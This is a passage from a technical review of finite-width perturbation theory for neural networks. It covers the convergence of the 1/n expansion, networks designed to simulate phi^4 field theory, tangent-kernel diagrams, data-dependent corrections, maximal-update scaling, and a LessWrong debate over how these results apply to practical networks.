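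The action that truncation replaces has a simple form in a linear network with one hidden layer and C_W = 1. Write G = gK, where g is an average of n squared standard Gaussians. The probability of g falls as exp(−n(g − 1 − log g)/2), and given g the output z has density proportional to exp(−z²/(2gK)). In a wide network, one value of g dominates the average over g. Minimising the total exponent gives g(g − 1) = z²/(nK), and therefore

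S = n(g − 1 − ½ log g), with g = ½[1 + √(1 + 4z²/(nK))],

up to loop corrections, which don't grow with n. Here g is the most likely relative variance of a network that has produced the output z. At n = 100, an output of ten standard deviations most likely comes from a network whose variance is 62 per cent above average.

This action rises steadily. For small z it is the usual parabola, and for z much larger than √(nK) it approaches √(n/K)|z|, a straight line. Expanding it in powers of z gives

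S = z²/(2K) − z⁴/(4nK²) + z⁶/(3n²K³) − 5z⁸/(8n³K⁴) + …

The quartic term agrees with the prediction from V = 2K². Because the signs alternate, the density would be proper if the series stopped at the sextic term but not if it stopped at the octic term. The series converges only for |z| < ½√(nK), which is five standard deviations at n = 100.

| Terms kept (n = 100, K = 1) | S at z = 4 | S at z = 8 |
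|---|---|---|
| z² | 8.00 | 32.0 |
| up to z⁴ | 7.36 | 21.8 |
| up to z⁶ | 7.50 | 30.5 |
| up to z⁸ | 7.46 | 20.0 |
| up to z¹⁰ | 7.47 | 35.0 |
| full expression | 7.47 | 26.0 |

This is the closest counterpart in a single layer to the energy limit of an effective field theory. Inside the limit, each further term improves the answer, while outside it more terms make things worse. The limit applies to the size of the output and grows as the square root of the width. (Roberts and Yaida use the word "cutoff" for a different quantity, the ratio of depth to width, which governs the failure at large depth.)

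Deeper networks have output distributions with fatter tails. Like Noci and colleagues, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2021), in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, derived exact output densities at a single input. The shape of the tails follows from a scaling argument. With no biases, multiplying all the weights in L layers by s multiplies the output z by s^L. The Gaussian action of the weights grows as s², so the action of a large output grows as |z|^(2/L). This is |z|² for a single layer, whose output is exactly Gaussian, |z| with one hidden layer, and |z|^(2/3) with two.

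With two or more hidden layers, the tails are so fat that E[exp(Jz)] is infinite for every J other than zero. The generating function from the earlier sections is then only a formal series, although its coefficients are still finite and give the correct moments. In linear networks of this depth, the moments don't determine the distribution, by Krein's criterion, as in the log-normal limit of deep ReLU networks. Bounded activation functions avoid these problems. For example, with one hidden layer of tanh neurons, G can't exceed C_b + C_W, so the tails fall at least as fast as those of a Gaussian with that variance.

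### Does the series converge?

Whether the expansion in 1/n converges depends on the quantity being expanded. The moments of a linear network with one hidden layer are finite polynomials in 1/n, so their expansions converge.

The probability density is different. At z = 0, the density of the same network divided by its Gaussian value is

√(n/2) Γ((n−1)/2)/Γ(n/2) = 1 + 3/(4n) + 25/(32n²) + …,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. The left side is infinite at n = 1, −1, −3, −5 and so on. Negative widths mean nothing for a network, but they matter for the series. Seen as a function of 1/n, these infinities crowd together around zero, and a power series can't converge beyond its nearest infinity. The series therefore diverges at every width.

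In practice the divergence is harmless. The terms shrink up to an order in 1/n of about 3n and then grow, and the smallest is of order e^(−πn). At n = 10 the exact ratio is 1.08372, and the terms up to 1/n⁴ give 1.08371.

Freeman Dyson argued in 1952 that the perturbation series of quantum electrodynamics diverges for a similar reason. If the sign of its coupling were reversed, the theory would be unstable, so the series can't converge on both sides of zero. Divergence is therefore not a difference between networks and field theories. At ordinary widths, the tails and the depth of the network limit the expansion long before divergence matters.

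### Networks as simulators of field theories

One can also start from a quantum field theory and design a random network whose output is the chosen field. *Viability of perturbative expansion for quantum field theories on neurons* analyses such a network for φ⁴ theory in up to four dimensions. Its inputs are actual positions in space, and the designer picks a local, positive coupling. If finite-width corrections were like ordinary short-distance effects, adjusting the mass and the coupling could absorb them.

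Each of the N neurons contributes one wave, a·cos(b·x + c)/√(b² + m²). The amplitude a is Gaussian, the phase c is uniform, and the wave vector b is uniform within a ball of radius Λ, which sets the shortest wavelength. At every N, the two-point correlator is exactly that of a free particle of mass m. Multiplying the probability of each set of parameters by exp(−(λ/24)∫φ⁴) adds the interaction, and the parameters are then no longer independent.

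Even at λ = 0, the connected four-point correlator is of order 1/N, as in other wide networks, and is non-local because every wave extends over all space. A draw with large amplitudes gives a strong field everywhere, so the strengths of the field at two points stay correlated however far apart they are. In position space, this unwanted interaction is small compared with a coupling of order one only if N is much larger than (Λ/m)^d in d dimensions, which is roughly the number of independent waves in a region the size of the particle's correlation length, 1/m. A four-dimensional theory needs far more than 10,000 neurons if this length is 10/Λ, and far more than 100 million if it is 100/Λ.

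In the free theory, four fields on the same neuron share one wave vector, up to sign, so the connected part is zero in momentum space except where the momenta match in special ways. A simulation can avoid those points, but when λ is nonzero, some errors remain at all momenta.

One source of error is a matter of counting. In a diagram with p lines, each line has to use a different neuron, which gives a factor

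N(N−1)…(N−p+1)/N^p ≈ 1 − p(p−1)/(2N).

In ordinary φ⁴ theory, diagrams with repeated loops on a propagator form a geometric series that sums to a shift of the mass. In the finite-width expansion, the diagram with one loop has three lines and a factor 1 − 3/N. The diagram with two loops in a row has five lines and a factor 1 − 10/N, whereas a geometric series would need 1 − 6/N. No choice of mass removes this difference, which multiplies the square of a loop that grows with the cutoff Λ, so the error depends on Λ.

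A remnant of this kind already appears in the four-point correlator at one loop, after the mass and coupling are matched to measured values. For d > 2, its relative size is (Λξ)^(d−2)/N, where ξ is the correlation length. At order k in the coupling, the paper expects errors of order (λ(Λξ)^(d−2))^k/N, which are small only if N grows with each order.

To remedy this, the paper proposes replacing φ⁴ in the interaction with a sum over products of four waves from four different neurons. This eliminates the loops that begin and end at the same vertex, along with most of the errors from several fields on one neuron. At one loop, the four-point correlator then has no error that depends on the cutoff. The new term can be computed from sums of the first four powers of the waves, so the work still grows only in proportion to N.

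The six-point correlator still depends on Λ, and we can see why by counting lines again. Its simplest diagram has seven lines and its one-loop diagrams have nine, so their factors are 1 − 21/N and 1 − 36/N. After we match the coupling to the four-point correlator, the one-loop part has the factor 1 − 18/N, but the term that should cancel its dependence on Λ has the factor 1 − 12/N. In four dimensions, this mismatch leaves an error proportional to (6/N) log(Λ²ξ²).

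The paper concludes that the 1/N corrections are non-renormalisable, meaning that a fixed set of adjustable couplings can't absorb their dependence on the cutoff. It considers the original design worse in this respect than quantum gravity, which needs one new term for each additional loop, because the network appears to need a new term for every higher correlator even at one loop. The calculation covers only weak coupling and this family of architectures, so whether another design would avoid the problem remains open.

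## Does the expansion describe trained networks?

The formulas so far describe networks at random initialisation. Gradient descent then changes the weights, and the resulting change in the output depends on the output's derivatives with respect to the weights. These derivatives vary between initialisations and also change during training, so predicting a trained network requires more correlators than K, V and S.

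### One step of training

Take one output f, one training input, and a loss whose derivative with respect to f is e. Yaida (2022), in *Meta-Principled Family of Hyperparameter Scaling Strategies*, expands the effect of a gradient step with learning rate η. In this simple case,

f → f − ηΘe + ½η²(dΘ)e² − …

Θ → Θ − 2η(dΘ)e + …

Here Θ is the NTK, which for one input and one output is a single number. It adds up the squared derivatives of f with respect to every weight, each multiplied by a learning-rate factor for that weight. In the neural-tangent scaling, which most finite-width calculations use, this factor is one over the number of inputs to the weight's neuron. The differential dΘ combines first and second derivatives of f, and second differentials determine how dΘ changes.

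A linear network with one hidden layer shows how large these effects are. Let the input be the number 1, with no biases, so that f = Σ a_i w_i. The n first-layer weights w_i have variance 1 and the n output weights a_i have variance 1/n. Then

Θ = (1/n) Σ w_i² + Σ a_i² and dΘ = 2f/n.

Across draws, Θ has mean 2 and standard deviation 2/√n. If the steps are very small and the loss is ½(f − y)², training leaves Θ² − 4f²/n unchanged. A network that starts at f = 0 and learns the target y therefore ends with

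Θ = √(Θ₀² + 4y²/n),

where Θ₀ is the initial value. At n = 100, learning the target y = 2 raises Θ from 2 to 2.04, a change of 2 per cent, while one draw typically differs from the mean by 10 per cent. Both effects vanish as n grows.

The same happens in deeper networks if the depth stays fixed. At infinite width the NTK is the same for every random initialization and doesn't change during training, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed random features. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) note in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers disagree about what "feature learning" means, but agree that it at least requires a network's hidden activations to change from their initial values. The activations don't change in this limit, so the network doesn't learn features even by that minimal standard.

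### Diagrams for the tangent kernel

At order 1/n, the joint statistics of the preactivations and the NTK consist of the shifts in their two averages, the tensor V, and four similar tensors. A and B describe how the NTK varies between draws, and D and F describe how it covaries with the preactivations. Guillen and colleagues need six more tensors for the first and second differentials.

Banta and colleagues derive their diagram rules from the fact that a layer is Gaussian once the layer below is fixed. This derivation doesn't work for the neural tangent kernel (NTK), because the NTK is quadratic in the weights. Guillen and colleagues instead postulate rules and prove that these rules reproduce the known layer-by-layer equations at order 1/n. They then extend the proof to all orders by adding vertices with more legs.

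Their diagrams add a pair of dotted lines, which stands for a fluctuation of the NTK. As in the two diagrams for V, one Gaussian average includes the vertices that share a neuron label, and a tensor from the layer below connects vertices with different labels.

The tensor F shows how this works. It measures how the NTK entry that links two different output neurons varies with the product of their preactivations. For a single input and equal widths, the two diagrams give

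F^(ℓ+1) = C_W² ⟨σ²σ′²⟩ Θ^(ℓ) + χ² F^(ℓ).

As in the recursion for V, each layer adds the first term and multiplies the inherited part by χ². A critical ReLU network with C_W = 2 and no biases has Θ^(ℓ) = ℓK/2, so each layer adds ℓK² and F^(ℓ) = ℓ(ℓ−1)K²/2. Relative to KΘ, the effect has size (ℓ−1)/n, so it again grows with the ratio of depth to width.

The repeated χ² is an instance of a general theorem. Guillen and colleagues prove that if the preactivations are critical, every cumulant that involves the NTK is critical too, at all orders in 1/n. Tuning C_W and C_b for the forward signal therefore also keeps the gradients from growing or decaying exponentially. Like the preactivation cumulants, the cumulants that involve the NTK can still grow as a power of depth, as F does.

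The diagrams also gave the first recursion for the shift in the average NTK. Two of its five terms pass on the shifts of K and Θ from the layer below, and the other three come from V, D and F. The shift is zero to all orders for scale-invariant activation functions at equal inputs. Others had proved this for the ReLU by different methods, and Guillen and colleagues extend it to all scale-invariant activation functions.

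A symmetry explains the result for a ReLU network without biases. Flipping the sign of every weight that feeds one neuron flips the sign of its preactivation but leaves its NTK entry, a sum of squared derivatives, unchanged. The neuron is therefore active in exactly half of the ensemble, whatever the value of that entry. So at any width, the average NTK of the next layer is K/2 plus C_W/2 times the average NTK of this layer. The theorem covers only the average, and individual draws still vary around it.

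Sampled networks agree with these formulas at initialisation. Computing the effect of training is harder, partly because the Taylor expansion needs a smooth activation function. Yaida therefore excludes the ReLU, whose slope jumps at zero, and says that smooth variants such as the GELU perform just as well in practice.

### How data change the counting

After training, the size of the corrections depends on the number of training examples as well as the width n. This dependence is easiest to calculate in Bayesian learning, which keeps the random ensemble but gives more weight to networks that fit the data. Gradient descent with weight decay and suitable random noise reaches this reweighted ensemble if it runs for long enough.

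Take the linear network with one hidden layer again, now with P training inputs and enough input components that the P × P kernel matrix K is invertible. If we fix the output weights, the outputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance gK, where g is the sum of the squared output weights. Before training, g is close to 1, and its probability falls as exp(−n(g − 1 − log g)/2). Requiring the network to fit the targets exactly multiplies this by

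g^(−P/2) exp(−Y/(2g)), with Y = yᵀK⁻¹y.

Y measures the size of the targets, and for a typical function from the random ensemble it is about P. The prior's exponent is proportional to n and the data's exponent to P, so their ratio determines how far g moves. The most likely value solves

g² − (1 − P/n) g − Y/n = 0.

To first order in 1/n, the solution is 1 + (Y − P)/n. The table compares this with the full solution for Y = 2P, where the targets' typical square is twice what the random ensemble would produce.

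| P/n | First order in 1/n | Full solution for g |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.84 |

The expansion is accurate when the number of training examples P is much smaller than the width n. It is useless at P/n = 10, even though the true g never exceeds 2. A fully connected network of width 1,000 trained on MNIST's 60,000 training images has P/n = 60.

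Under gradient descent without noise, P orthogonal inputs with targets of ±1 act roughly like one input with target √P, if we ignore the initial output and the chance overlaps between the inputs' random features. The earlier formula then gives Θ = 2√(1 + P/n), so the change in the NTK also depends on P/n.

Ringel and colleagues find the same problem in nonlinear networks. Each term of their series sums over the P training points, so they expect poor convergence unless P is much smaller than the width n, which is typically about 1,000 in fully connected networks. Their most interesting first-order term contains three factors of the infinite-width theory's prediction error and has a prefactor of P²/n. If the squared error falls as P^(−α), the term scales as P^(2−3α/2)/n. At fixed width, it shrinks with more data only if α is above 4/3, but the measured exponents they quote are about 1 in some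 settings and between 0.26 and 0.58 in others. If the width grows as √P, so that the number of parameters grows in proportion to P, the term stays constant at α = 1 and still grows for smaller α.

Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel (2025), in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, study trained networks with a weak interaction, averaged over the choice of training set. They sort the components of the output function by their kernel eigenvalues, remove those with the smallest eigenvalues, which the data determine least well, and rescale the rest. Unlike the flow through layers, this renormalisation step keeps part of the same field, as Wilson's does. The finite-width correction enters as the square of the total squared error, so it is non-local. The interaction matters less as the training set size P grows, and the learning curve approaches that of the infinitely wide network. This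 behaviour breaks down if the target has too much weight in the components with small eigenvalues. The calculation also assumes a weak interaction from the start, so it doesn't show that the interaction stays weak in networks whose kernel the data have strongly reshaped.

### Letting the kernel respond

The quadratic equation for g goes beyond perturbation theory, because it balances the data against the prior without assuming that g stays close to 1. Several theories do the same for more general networks. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, classify these theories as non-perturbative, separate from expansions in the nonlinear terms and expansions in the non-Gaussian cumulants. The non-perturbative theories most naturally apply in the limit where P and n grow together at a fixed ratio.

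The simplest approach is kernel scaling, which assumes that the data rescale the infinite-width kernel by a single factor. This is exact for the linear network above, where the factor is g. For nonlinear networks, it relies on certain weighted sums over the data being nearly Gaussian. A self-consistent equation then determines the factor. Ringel and colleagues report that kernel scaling accurately predicts the test outputs of networks with 1,000 hidden neurons, and they cite similar success for nonlinear networks on real datasets.

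If the network fits the data exactly, multiplying the kernel by a number g changes the uncertainty of the predictions but not their average. With noise, it acts like a change in the noise level. The number of examples needed by a network that kernel scaling describes therefore grows with the problem's size at about the same rate as in the infinite-width theory.

Kernel adaptation also lets the kernel change shape. If the target depends on one direction in a high-dimensional input, the trained kernel can become more sensitive to that direction, which reduces the number of examples the network needs. Ringel and colleagues call kernel adaptation accurate in the mean-field scaling described below but only partly accurate in the standard one. Helias and colleagues derive both approaches and explain how they relate.

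A third theory uses large deviations, the study of events whose probability falls exponentially with n. Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, divide the network's outputs by √n and multiply the loss by n. As n grows, the trained ensemble then concentrates on the outputs h and the kernel κ that minimise

½ Σ (h − y)² + ½ hᵀκ⁻¹h + I(κ).

The first term measures the fit, the second is the action of a Gaussian with covariance κ, and I(κ) penalizes kernels that differ from the infinite-width one. The best κ provably differs from the infinite-width kernel unless all the targets are zero.

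The kernel can change even at infinite width because an output of order one after the division by √n was of order √n before it. For the linear network with P fixed and Y of order n, the quadratic equation gives g = ½[1 + √(1 + 4Y/n)]. This is the same formula as in the previous section for a single very large output, with Y in place of z²/K. The large-deviation theory sums all the tree diagrams of the collective field and leaves out the loops. The experiments cover only networks with one hidden layer, where the theory also matches features of moderately wide networks, such as their non-Gaussian tails.

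### Maximal-update scaling

Feature learning does not have to disappear at infinite width. Suppose we divide the output of the linear network by √n and raise the learning rate to compensate. To reach the target y, the original sum Σ a_i w_i now has to reach √n·y, and the formula for the final NTK becomes

Θ = √(Θ₀² + 4y²).

For y = 1, the NTK grows by about 41 per cent at any width. Mean-field scaling applies this idea to networks with one hidden layer, and the maximal-update parametrisation (μP) extends it to deeper networks.

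Yaida derives a family of scalings that connects the neural-tangent one to μP. It follows from two requirements: preactivations in the hidden layers stay of order one, and every layer contributes equally to learning. These leave one free number s between 0 and 1, with the output weights' variance reduced by a further factor n^(−s). The neural-tangent scaling has s = 0 and μP has s = 1. The strength of feature learning is governed by

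γ = L/n^(1−s).

For a network with 10 layers of width 1,000, γ is 0.01 at s = 0, about 0.3 at s = 1/2 and 10 at s = 1. Perturbation theory in training works only if γ is small. A large network can keep learning features at any s if its depth grows as n^(1−s), which means depth proportional to width at s = 0 and constant depth at s = 1.

At initialisation, μP changes only the output layer. The hidden layers have the same K, V and S as before, and V/K² still grows with depth. The earlier loop expansion therefore remains valid for the initial network, but the expansion of its training does not.

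The main practical use of μP is hyperparameter transfer, which means tuning settings such as the learning rate on a small model and reusing them on a large one. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment with transformers of different widths, in which the best learning rate falls with width under the standard parametrisation and stays nearly constant under μP. The theory takes the width to infinity, but practical networks have widths much smaller than their datasets, and the method works better than the theory can explain.

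Ringel and colleagues use perturbation theory to obtain the same kind of scaling, by requiring that the leading 1/n correction stay the same as the network grows. The derivation holds for small P, but the result seems to remain useful for large P, and they have no explanation for this either. Peraza Coppola and colleagues suggest that a small and a large network with matching hyperparameters lie on one renormalisation trajectory, which would make their statistics comparable.

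### The dispute over practical networks

In 2022, jylin04 summarised Roberts and Yaida's monograph on the forum LessWrong and called it a significant advance in understanding neural networks. A commenter disagreed, noting that the results concern the neural-tangent scaling, in which widening a network eventually stops it from learning features. Networks keep learning features as they widen under μP, so the commenter argued that the theory mostly measures the damage from a bad choice of parametrisation. The commenter also argued that the expansion is most accurate near the frozen limit, where the network learns least, and that a network that learns a lot would need more terms than anyone can calculate.

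Roberts and Yaida replied that practitioners commonly use something close to the neural-tangent scaling, and that finite networks do learn features in this scaling. According to them, many successful networks, from simple multilayer perceptrons to GPT-3, have a depth-to-width ratio L/n of about 0.01 and at most 0.1. The neglected terms are of order (L/n)², so the leading correction should be fairly accurate. μP lies in the strongly coupled regime, where their solution for the trained network fails, so preferring it would give up a useful tool for interpretation.

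The size of the error depends on the architecture as well as on L/n. In the deep ReLU network solved exactly earlier, the first-order fourth moment is too low by about 0.1 per cent at L/n = 0.01 and by 9 per cent at L/n = 0.1, where (L/n)² is only 1 per cent. For tanh at L/n = 0.1, the leading correction is only 0.07, but the relative variance of the gradients is 0.27. The reply is therefore accurate at the lower end of its range but inaccurate at the upper end for ReLU networks.

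GPT-3 is also a residual network, so its 96 layers and width of 12,288 do not enter the formulas in the same way. Its layers add smaller fluctuations, so the correction at initialisation is more likely to be small.

The more serious difficulty is that the reply is based only on powers of L/n and leaves out the number of training examples, P. In the Bayesian calculations the corrections grow with P/n, and large models have far more training examples than neurons per layer. A small L/n is therefore not enough to make the leading correction accurate after training. The expansion is more likely to be accurate for fine-tuning, where a trained model learns a further task from relatively little data. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models behave almost linearly in their parameters during fine-tuning.

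Opinion on the choice of scaling has moved towards the commenter's view. In 2022, Yaida wrote that nobody had yet run fair and systematic tests of which scaling works best. Simon and colleagues now write that μP is the scaling to use and that the infinite-width limit with a frozen NTK is probably not the right one to study. Infinite-width limits still attract interest, though. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a LessWrong author partly withdrew an earlier criticism after rereading work on infinite width and depth.

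### Is there an optimal ratio of depth to width?

Roberts and Yaida also argue that networks should be neither too wide nor too deep. In the neural-tangent scaling, a larger L/n lets a network learn more features, but its gradients also vary more from seed to seed, so training is less reliable. They therefore expect each activation function to have an optimal ratio, and an information-theoretic calculation in their appendix puts that ratio where perturbation theory works. *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) goes further, arguing that the leading correction captures the essence of deep learning because successful networks have a small but nonzero ratio.

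The argument against excessive depth applies to every scaling. μP leaves the hidden layers unchanged at initialisation, so signals also fluctuate in μP networks that are too deep, at least in those without residual connections. The argument for a nonzero L/n depends on the neural-tangent scaling, under which networks need it to learn features. Under μP, networks learn features even at infinite width, so there is no comparable reason to keep them narrow.

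Simon and colleagues call the opposing view the "Discretization Hypothesis". It treats a real network as a finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a grid approximates a continuous fluid. On this view, finite size saves computation but typically makes performance worse. They say many theorists believe the hypothesis but nobody has proved it. A general benefit of finite size that no other method can provide would refute it. Feature learning in the neural-tangent scaling is not such a benefit, because μP provides it at infinite width.

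### Hopes for interpretability

Interpretability research tries to explain what a trained network computes in terms that people can understand. The monograph's formula for a trained network has the form of a regression on "effective features" that adapt to the data, and jylin04 suggested that these features might be more natural units of explanation than single neurons. One obstacle is that the number of effective features grows with the number of weights, so even a small network has very many. Roberts and Yaida welcomed the idea and suggested that readers might learn general lessons from their solvable model of feature learning even if they reject its scaling.

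*Renormalization Redux*, a later LessWrong post, aims to apply renormalisation to the features themselves, discarding unimportant interactions to leave a simpler description. It notes that a network has at least three competing scales, its width, its depth and some scale of the data, and that nobody has settled how they are related. It calls its own research questions "wildly speculative". It also notes that the encouraging experiments so far use MNIST, whose digits a nearly Gaussian model can learn, and that their results are unlikely to carry over to tasks that need richer features.

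In the discussion below the post, its authors say they don't think of AI systems as nearly Gaussian, since nearly Gaussian models can represent only correlations in the data. When researchers explain part of a network with a few discrete features, they usually measure only how much the explanation leaves out. The post's authors propose modeling that remainder as a nearly Gaussian theory, in which perturbation theory could apply even if it fails for the network as a whole.
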